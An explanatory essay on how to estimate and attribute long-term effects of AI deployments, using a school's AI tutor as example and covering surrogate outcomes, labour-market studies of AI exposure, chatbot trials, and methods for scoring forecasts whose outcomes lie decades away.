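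The Netflix figure measures how often the early and later results lead to the same decision, which is easier to get right than the size of the effect. If an effect shrinks by half between the second week and the second month, the company may still launch the product. The two-month result also includes data from the first two weeks, which makes agreement more likely. The finding is useful to a company choosing between two page layouts, but a board weighing the tutor's benefit against a cost of $2,000 per pupil needs to know how large the effect is.

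The size of an effect can change a lot over time. For 21 months, the music-streaming service Pandora randomly varied how many advertisements its listeners heard, and the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. The researchers also estimated the long-term effects without using the random assignment, as they would have had to without an experiment. They used several standard statistical techniques, including detailed controls for differences between listeners, but the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

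That result is directly relevant to the surrogate index, because its first-step model is usually estimated from data without random assignment. The workshop's experts expected such models to be biased on their own platforms, but two organisations that use them reported that the resulting decisions mostly matched those based on the true long-term outcomes.

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used six months of data on payments and reading habits to choose which subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. These choices performed about as well as choices based on actual long-term revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power to detect a difference.

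#### Where the sign reverses

According to the workshop's experts, reversals are more common in three areas: content quality; aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue until players leave; and pricing, when customers book far ahead and the early bookings are not typical of the rest.

The clearest example comes from Facebook, whose formula for ranking posts in users' feeds contains terms that push low-quality material down. To measure the lasting effect of these terms, Facebook removed some of them for a long time for a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout. The terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" pages made the most difference.

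After one month, the users with the lower-quality feed were more active by most measures, seeing about 0.4% more posts and other items, for example. After two years, they were less active overall than users with the normal feed. A manager who had stopped the experiment after a month would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity on Facebook, and might have removed them for everyone.

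The surrogate in this reversal was the most natural one, an early measurement of the outcome itself, rather than an elaborate index. Both the early measurement and the later outcome were activity on Facebook, yet the early measurement gave the wrong direction for the long-run effect. The workshop's experts consider this kind of surrogate hard to improve on in ordinary cases.

Other companies have seen the same pattern. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was above a comparison group's after three months. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, users at first typed more searches to find what they wanted, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

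An AI tutor could easily produce such a reversal. Pupils might use a tutor more, and enjoy it more, if it gives them answers instead of making them think, until they reach a course for which they never learned the basics. Sigerson and colleagues describe a problem with feeds and search engines, and mention that companies adjusting their chatbots may face a similar one.

It is hard to say how rare reversals are. The experts believed that they are overrepresented in published research because they make more interesting papers. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and the long experiments are not a representative sample. Companies usually end an ordinary experiment early if its effects are very large, whether good or bad, and they tend to reserve long-term holdouts for the changes with the most impact. The experiments also measure commercial outcomes,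 so a lasting rise in activity doesn't show that users are better off.

### Why the "long run" is rarely longer than a decade

For an online platform, the long run usually means a few months. The workshop's standard problem was to use seven days of data to predict activity after six months. Economists testing the method on social programmes have mostly worked with outcomes five to twelve years away, and only one of the nine development trials reached twenty years.

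The age of the data limits the estimate. To learn how scores at twelve or thirteen relate to earnings at thirty-two, an analyst needs data on people who are already thirty-two. For an estimate made in 2027, those people would have been twelve in 2007 or earlier. They finished school before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and began their careers in a labour market without it. The pupils who get the tutor will be looking for work in the late 2030s and the 2040s, when scores may relate to earnings differently.

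Comparability requires that pupils with the same scores and background earn the same in both periods. A change that raises or lowers everyone's pay by the same amount would do no harm, because it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's. But a change in how much scores affect earnings could make the prediction wrong. If AI does most routine calculation by 2047, and each 0.1 SD in mathematics is worth 0.5% of earnings instead of 1%, the gain from higher scores falls from 2% to 1%. If employers pay more for people who can check an AI's reasoning, the gain might instead rise to 3%. Collecting more old records wouldn't help, since they would only give a more precise estimate of how scores used to affect earnings.

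AI can also change what a test score means. A pupil who did well in algebra in 2007 had probably spent many hours working through problems alone, while a pupil with the same score in 2027 may have had an AI model explain each step. If some of the earlier pupils' later earnings came from those hours of practice, applying the old link between scores and pay to the new pupils will overstate how much a higher score adds to their earnings. This includes pupils in the control group who use AI at home.

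Companies see the same problem on a smaller scale. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index built from notification experiments can be very misleading for ranking experiments, and can go out of date as the notifications themselves change. Their experts also expected simple surrogates to perform poorly for new products and radical changes. Problems also arise when a company keeps altering the treatment during the trial or starts optimising the surrogate itself.

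An analyst can at least look for signs that the link between mathematics scores and later pay is changing. People who were twelve in 2015 turn twenty-four in 2027, so the analyst can compare their early pay with that of people who were twelve in 2005 and had the same scores. If scores predict pay less strongly in the younger group, the estimate of the tutor's effect on pay should be lowered. This check covers only the first years of a career and only the changes that AI has caused so far.

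### Newer methods and what they still require

Several methods published in 2026 drop or weaken one of the assumptions. Each needs some other kind of data instead.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, account for hidden traits such as motivation or ability by using two imperfect measures of the trait. One, such as an aptitude test taken before a training programme, must not affect the early results or be affected by the programme. The other, such as a survey of attitudes taken afterwards, must not directly affect later earnings. When tested on Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the trial's actual results in cases where the standard index was biased. It still assumes that the programme affects the outcome only through the surrogates. If an AI tutor damages study habits and nobody measures them, this method will miss the damage too.

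In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) avoid the surrogacy assumption by learning from past experiments rather than from individuals observed in the past. They use data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55, they use earlier experiments whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days. Treatment effects in these data followed a different trend over time from the outcomes themselves, which is evidence against the standard assumptions.

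This approach also relies on a weaker assumption of comparability, since only the most similar past experiments need to resemble the new one. But it requires at least as many completed long experiments as early measurements in the model, and usually far more. Bibaut and colleagues also need many past experiments to separate the effect of early engagement from the effects of things like free time. DoorDash can complete enough experiments in a year or two, but estimating the tutor's effect on earnings at thirty-two would require dozens of completed twenty-year trials of similar products.

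Liu and colleagues propose a method that protects against bad surrogates. It first estimates the effect without assuming surrogacy, from the people whose final outcomes are available. It then compares this benchmark with estimates that rely on various sets of surrogates, and uses one only if the gain in precision appears to outweigh the bias. The benchmark requires final outcomes for at least some participants in both groups, and for the tutor those won't exist until 2047. The board could use the method much sooner for an outcome such as finishing high school, which the first pupils will do in about 2033.

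## Working out afterwards what an AI deployment caused

In 2047 the school district will be able to find out what its former pupils earn. If the average is $61,200, the seller may say that the tutor added $1,200 of that. Tax records won't show what the pupils would have earned without the tutor, so someone will have to estimate that before the seller can take any credit.

### Why the outcome does not reveal its cause

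Once nearly everybody uses an AI system, the few people who don't are a poor comparison group, because they probably differed from the users before the system arrived. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. The whole gap existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An analyst with only the later records could easily have mistaken it for a benefit of chatbots.

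A deployment can also affect people who never use it. Imagine 100 young people in jobs that AI can do and 100 in a comparison group, in jobs that it can't. AI displaces five people from the first group, and all five find work in the second. The groups now number 95 and 105. Because the deployment also enlarged the comparison group, employment in the exposed jobs is about 10% lower than in the others, although nobody is out of work.

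Updates make it unclear which version of a product caused the result. If the seller changes the tutor's underlying model every few months, a pupil who uses it for three years has used perhaps a dozen versions. Even a perfect comparison in 2047 would measure only their combined effect, so it wouldn't show whether one harmful version had cancelled out the good done by the rest.

Pupils will also use other companies' products, and the separate effects of these products may not sum to their combined effect. Suppose average earnings would be $60,000 with neither the tutor nor a rival homework assistant, $61,000 with either one alone, and $61,200 with both. Removing either product from pupils who have both would lower their average earnings by only $200. By that measure the two companies' effects total $400, even though the products together raised earnings by $1,200. One could credit each company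 with $600, but that split is a convention, and no data could show that it is correct.

The rival might also have offered a similar product if the tutor had never existed. Suppose three years with the tutor add $1,200 to a pupil's yearly earnings, $400 for each year of use, and the rival would have launched an equally good product one year after the tutor. The release then added only $400 to the first pupils' yearly earnings, and nothing for pupils who started after the date the rival would have launched. Nobody can observe that date, though the rival's internal plans would be some evidence. The release may also have led the rival to launch sooner, in which case it deserves some credit for the early effects of the rival's product.

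### How many people a comparison needs

Even a perfect randomised trial can miss a small effect because people's lives differ so much for other reasons. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

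The seller's $1,200 is 0.03 SD, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 17,400 people per group. Detecting 0.01 SD, or $400 a year, takes about 157,000 per group, because dividing the effect by three multiplies the sample by nine. Effects this small are still worth knowing about when a product reaches a whole country, because $400 each for 50 million workers is $20 billion a year.

The numbers grow much larger if people affect one another. To capture effects on non-users, researchers have to assign whole communities to get the system or go without. People in the same community share employers and schools, so each additional person there adds less new information. The sample must grow by a factor of

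1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each community and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With communities of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 51. Detecting 0.01 SD then takes about 8 million people per group, or 8,000 communities with the system and 8,000 without. The United States has only about 13,000 public school districts. Studying larger communities barely helps, since the trial would still need more than 7,800 of them in each group.

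Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for things that predict the outcome, such as parents' income. Replacing the trial with a huge set of ordinary records doesn't solve the problem. If users would have earned 1% more than non-users anyway, an estimate from 50 million people's records will be very precise but will still include that 1% as if the AI had caused it.

### AI and early-career jobs

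Economists are already having this argument about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young people in the most exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the others.

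Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. These patterns fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

One reason for their caution is that the exposed occupations were already on an unusual path. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose about 13 percentage points during the pandemic and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic rise by about November 2022, but a simple return to normal doesn't explain the rest. However, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before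 ChatGPT*, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, the supposed cause, was released.

Education is harder to separate from the effect of AI. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative decline in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18% to 9%. The payroll data can't show which figure is better. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, 9% is better because the adjustment removes a decline that AI didn't cause. But the adjustment would remove part of AI's real effect if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, which would make 18% the better figure.

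The decline may also be smaller in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, where it could have been due to chance. The figures from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration.

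Other researchers have confirmed the decline but not its cause. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker that found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In November 2026, Meng and Chen reported in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that young workers in exposed jobs had suffered similar relative declines around earlier recessions, before generative AI existed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. That result is compatible with the payroll findings, because graduates who take jobs in less exposed occupations would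 not be counted as unemployed.

#### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

If AI caused the decline in early-career employment, one would expect the decline to be largest at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Given their margin of error, adoption could explain at most about 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

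Newer studies have conflicting results. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares Danish firms with their own earlier growth paths. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) covers firms in 41 countries, and Business Standard summarised its results in *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) uses spending data from customers of the payments company Ramp.

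| Study | Firms and period | Result at adopting firms |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces, to December 2024 | No detectable change in total hours or young workers' share |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first used AI in 2023, to late 2025 | Employment fell 11% further below its earlier path than at non-adopters |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | 41 countries, five years | Senior staff up 6.7%, junior staff down 3% |
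| Kharazian | More than 21,000 US firms, two years after adoption | Staff up 10.2%, entry-level staff up 12% at the heaviest spenders |

Kharazian's result is the easiest to doubt, because the adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital than other firms. Bonin and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each firm with its own past, though a firm that had been growing unusually fast might have slowed down anyway. They found the effect only in firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it came mostly from reduced hiring.

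The two Danish studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Bonin and colleagues, who found an effect, had almost another year of data and identified adopters from an official survey of firms, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard's upper limit is also roughly a quarter, though of a different decline. In both studies, most of the decline had causes other than what adopting firms did.

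Some of those reasons could still involve AI. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, or lose business to a competitor that uses AI. In the first case, AI reduces the firm's hiring, but the effect is hidden because the firm counts as a non-adopter. Economists call an effect that reaches both adopters and non-adopters the "missing intercept", because it disappears when one group is subtracted from the other. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that it was small in Denmark up to 2024, because adopters' own pay and employment had barely changed, so there was little effect to spread to non-adopters. That argument is weaker for late 2025 if Bonin and colleagues are right that adopters had cut back by then.

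The evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people at some firms. It doesn't justify attributing the full 19% shortfall to AI, and it is even weaker evidence about the effect of any one company's product.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each possible cause would produce a different pattern. If using AI reduces hiring, the fall should begin after each firm starts using it and be largest for the tasks it automates. If firms are acting on expectations, hiring should fall before adoption, including at firms that never adopt. If interest rates are the cause, hiring should fall by similar amounts in equally rate-sensitive jobs, whether or not AI can do them, and the fall should ease as rates come down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their estimate barely changed when they adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates, and that the gap kept widening after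 rates had peaked.

Existing data can't test all of these predictions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would frequently record everyone's employment, age and occupation. The firms in their own data are anonymous, so they can't match a fall in hiring to the date a firm bought AI. The Danish survey identifies adopters but doesn't record when each worker began using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, inferred adoption at more than 280,000 American firms from job advertisements seeking people to integrate AI. This method would miss a firm that gave its staff chatbots without advertising for anyone.

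AI companies already have dated records of which firms bought their products and how much each firm used them. Linking those records to payroll data would show whether changes in employment or pay followed adoption. But firms choose when to adopt, so something else could have caused both the adoption and the changes. The best evidence would come from an AI company that offered early access or discounts to randomly chosen firms.

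### Short trials of chatbots

Researchers can randomise chatbot use by individuals much more easily, and several have done so to study its effects on loneliness and learning. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have conversations on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

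People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show how people would have fared without one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, did include people without a chatbot and found that a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, but it followed them for only a week.

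Trials of learning are often shorter still. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In the exam that followed, which was taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while students who had used the hinting version scored about the same as that group.

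This is good evidence that practice marks can mislead, and that design matters. But the exam came at the end of the same session, so nobody knows whether the 17% loss would grow over three years of such practice or vanish as students learned to use the chatbot better. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes both possibilities in online products, where interest in a new feature often wears off and some benefits appear only once people are used to it.

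As with the tutor, results from a few people may not carry over to a whole society. If a lonely person's friend also gets a chatbot and calls less often, the effect on both could be quite different from the effect when only one of them has a chatbot.

### Two cases with long follow-up

Moving to Opportunity is the best-known example of a trial whose main result came late. From 1994 to 1998, the US government held a lottery among 4,604 families in public housing in five cities. Some families won a voucher they could use only in a low-poverty neighbourhood, some won an ordinary housing voucher, and the rest got neither. Follow-ups over the next ten to fifteen years found that the adults were healthier but weren't clearly earning more, and that the children's test scores had hardly changed.

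Chetty, Hendren and Katz then linked the lottery records to tax returns for *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016). Children whose families used the low-poverty voucher before they turned thirteen earned about $3,500 a year more in their mid-twenties, a gain of 31%. Children who were older when they moved did not gain and may have lost slightly. A forecast that used the early test scores as surrogates would probably have missed the benefit.

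The researchers could find this gain nearly two decades later because the lottery had created a fair comparison group and someone had kept the list.

No lottery decided who got social media, and more than twenty years after Facebook began, researchers still disagree about how social media has affected adolescents' mental health. The closest thing to a trial was Facebook's expansion, which reached American colleges one after another from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (*Social Media and Mental Health*, 2022) compared changes in students' survey answers at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

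That is some of the strongest evidence of harm, but it concerns college students using early Facebook on computers. Sceptics doubt that it says much about a thirteen-year-old watching short videos on a phone. The comparison also ended once every college had Facebook, so it can't show the effect of growing up with the site. Sceptics also cite weak correlations in large surveys, such as Orben and Przybylski's (2019) finding that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. People who think the harm is serious reply that such surveys measure use badly, and that a small average effect can hide severe harm to some children.

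Part of the dispute is about the counterfactual. In a 2020 study, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being rose by about 0.09 SD. Someone who quits on their own may miss plans their friends make there, whereas if Facebook didn't exist, the friends would make those plans some other way. The college study comes closer to comparing life with and without Facebook because whole campuses got it at once. The two designs would give different answers even if both were carried out perfectly, and the same will be true for studies of AI companions.

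### Planning for attribution before a launch

The school district could make the 2047 question much easier to answer by choosing at random which schools get the tutor in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Schools still waiting provide the comparison, and every school gets the tutor in the end. After 2029, the comparison is between pupils who had the tutor for more years and those who had it for fewer, so the difference in earnings is smaller and harder to detect. One district also has far too few schools. At the correlation used above, detecting a $1,200 difference would take about 890 schools of 1,000 pupils in each group, so many districts would have to run the same rollout and pool their results.

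A long holdout withholds a product from some users after everyone else has it, so that the two groups can still be compared. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven online platforms run some experiments on single features for three months or more. In one that lasted over a year, Facebook sent some people only the most relevant notifications. At first they spent less time on the site than the control group, but after a year they spent more. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% early on but by only 2.5% later.

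An AI developer could keep a small random group of users on an older version and give them only urgent safety fixes. Comparing them with other users would measure the effect of the updates, but not the effect of having AI at all. To measure that, some people would have to go without the product for years, and many of them would use a competitor's. Withholding a product also becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that it helps.

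Usage records make either design more informative. If the seller logs which version each pupil used, on what dates and for how long, researchers can check whether results changed after a particular update. The district would need consent to link the logs to later school and tax records, and would have to store the logs somewhere that will outlast the seller. Usage records alone can't replace random assignment, because keen pupils will use any tutor more.

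The district should also name its main outcomes before introducing the tutor. A researcher who tests twenty unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the tutor has no effect. Over twenty years, researchers will have far more than twenty outcomes to test, and both the seller and its critics will have reasons to pick those that support their case. Researchers can still report unexpected effects, such as a change in friendships, but should treat them as ideas to test in the next group of schools.

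## Scoring estimates whose outcomes lie decades away

A staggered rollout will help researchers in 2047, but the school board has to choose a tutor in 2027. If it wants to reward careful forecasters and ignore careless ones, it needs a way to grade forecasts long before the outcome is known. The board also has to decide how much a gain in 2047 is worth compared with money or well-being today, which even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle.

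### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose grading forecasters against one another. For the tutor, it would work like this:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Ask everyone to forecast the tutor's effect on earnings in 2047.
3. Find each team's median forecast.
4. Pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

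The board could pay the prizes the same week. To win one, a forecaster has to predict what a group of capable strangers will conclude. If she expects them to be unbiased, hard-working and about as well informed as she is, her own best estimate is also her best prediction of their conclusion, so she has an incentive to report it honestly.

A small model shows when this breaks down. Let t be the forecaster's honest estimate and b the amount by which she expects the other team's median to differ from it. If she puts weight α on being right and weight π on the prize, she chooses the report f that minimises

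α(f − t)² + π(f − t − b)²,

which gives f = t + πb/(α + π). In the version that Karger and colleagues analyse, b is zero and she reports t. But suppose she privately thinks the tutor does nothing and expects the other team to settle on the seller's advertised 2%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she will report 1%, and a larger prize would move her closer to 2%.

Forecasters can also save themselves work by giving an obvious answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable if all three give it, because anyone who gives a different one loses the prize. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the work, and everyone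 expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

A shared mistake is harder to deal with. If both teams sincerely believe the 2% figure, they will agree and collect their prizes, and the scores won't show the error.

#### The two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within four weeks, on topics such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One competed for prizes based on the outcomes, one competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and one entered a lottery that ignored accuracy. The table shows median errors in standard deviations, measured from the lottery group's mean. Lower values are better.

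| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across the full range | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring improved central forecasts about as much as scoring on outcomes did, but it did slightly worse on the full range of percentiles that people gave (p = 0.03). Lehmann's review of more than 25 such methods, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), points out that the participants were predicting a panel that forecast much better than they did. They therefore had good reason to treat its forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other might behave differently.

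In the second experiment, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated the impact of 13 policies or bundles of policies on the number of American Covid deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a federal mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths that year, and more than 40,000 if it was combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order.

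Nobody can directly check the policy effects that the teams forecast. Later studies supported some of their ranking, such as placing a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people low, but several found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. The teams agreed closely about policies, but their forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked, were much too low. The pooled median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when almost 379,000 were reported, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 were reported by the end of September.

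Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they estimated the average difference at 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range scenarios, and the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity used it. Its only proven benefit so far is that it makes people try harder on questions that resolve in a few weeks.

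### Markets and peer prediction

An ordinary prediction market pays traders once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that doesn't need to observe the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each trader, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 traders on average. The last forecast is then used in place of the outcome, because the last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts.

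Most traders earn money by moving the forecast closer to the final one. If a trader raises the probability from 50% to 70% and the market closes at 80%, the payment is

0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17.

If the market closes at 40%, the trader loses 0.17. The last few traders get a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the person who sets the final forecast.

This market can reward someone who brings new evidence that later traders find convincing, but it can't correct a mistake that all the traders share. The proof that traders do best by reporting honestly also assumes that their private information is independent once the true answer is fixed, which is doubtful if they have all read the same study of AI tutors. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also warns that real traders may care about the outcome and that their predictions may affect it.

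Lehmann describes two experiments with simpler self-resolving markets. In one, play-money traders guessed the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as traders in an ordinary market, but many had failed a test on the rules. In the other, with 78 people, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. A newer design, *Evidence Markets* (2026), settles bets on the evidence participants submit instead of on the final forecast.

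Peer prediction scores each person's answer by how well it predicts someone else's. A journal editor, for instance, could ask a reviewer how likely another reviewer is to recommend the same paper. The method can detect whether people's answers contain information about something they have all observed, but it can't show whether that something is the paper's quality or its author's fame.

Participants can also cheat. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, players in a repeated peer-prediction game soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more honest. The experiment favoured the flat fee, because the game made cheating unusually easy and honesty took no effort. Lehmann nevertheless concludes that the evidence for the whole family of methods is too "sparse and weak" to recommend using them yet. Telling people that honest answers will maximise their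 reward, without explaining how, has worked in several studies, but the claim may be untrue, and it stops working if people learn to distrust it.

### Consistency checks and early milestones

Some bad forecasts contradict themselves. An analyst who predicts that an AI tutor will raise girls' earnings by 1% and boys' by 2% can't consistently predict that it will raise average earnings by 3%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten consistency rules into a test for AI models. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities.

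Some rules tracked accuracy much better than others. Under one rule, the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens must equal the probability of both. Models that broke this rule less also had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 on the forecasting-website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Part of the relationship probably reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

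A forecast of the tutor's effect can be consistent and still completely wrong, because consistency is easy to achieve without knowledge. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules they targeted but not reliably more accurate. The checks may also become less useful as models improve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle basic logical structure, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent.

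To get some evidence sooner, the board could ask forecasters for the tutor's effect on test scores in 2028 and graduation in 2033 as well as on earnings in 2047. A forecaster who is badly wrong about the 2028 scores probably misunderstands the product. But a forecaster can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about how they affect pay, which nobody can check until the pupils start work.

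Choice-matching, another method in Lehmann's review, uses milestones to encourage honesty about the distant question. In Lehmann's example, people forecast how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's reward depends on their own accuracy about 2030 and on that of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A sceptic who pretends to be an optimist therefore expects a lower reward, because it would depend partly on optimists' 2030 forecasts, which she expects to be wrong.

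The method works only if people think the two questions are linked. A study in Warsaw paired support for solar panels with donations to reforestation, but only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and up to 25% thought they moved in opposite directions.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose an analyst warns that an AI tutor has an 80% chance of weakening pupils' study habits. The seller redesigns the product in response, and study habits don't suffer. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, although it may have been the most useful forecast the board received.

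Researchers call forecasts performative when they affect what they predict, and sometimes no such forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example in which the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% prevents the cases it predicts, and a forecast of 50% or less lets them happen.

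Even when a correct forecast exists, the usual scoring rules may not reward it. Suppose the harm from the tutor has a 40% chance if the seller does nothing, a redesign removes it, and the chance of a redesign equals the probability p that the analyst announces. The chance of harm is then 0.4(1 − p). An announcement of 29% is correct, because it leaves a 29% chance of harm. But the expected Brier score is

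0.4 − 1.2p + 1.8p²,

which is lowest at p = 33%, when the actual chance is only 27%. Exaggerating the danger slightly improves the score, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a forecast can influence its own outcome, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Errors above 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. In one of their examples, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether savers withdraw their money, and announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance would make that the true probability. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to choose 10%, even though that would make a run much less likely.

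Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a forecast is informative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always achieve calibration, even when their forecasts change events, but that a perfectly calibrated forecast may still explain none of the variation in what happens.

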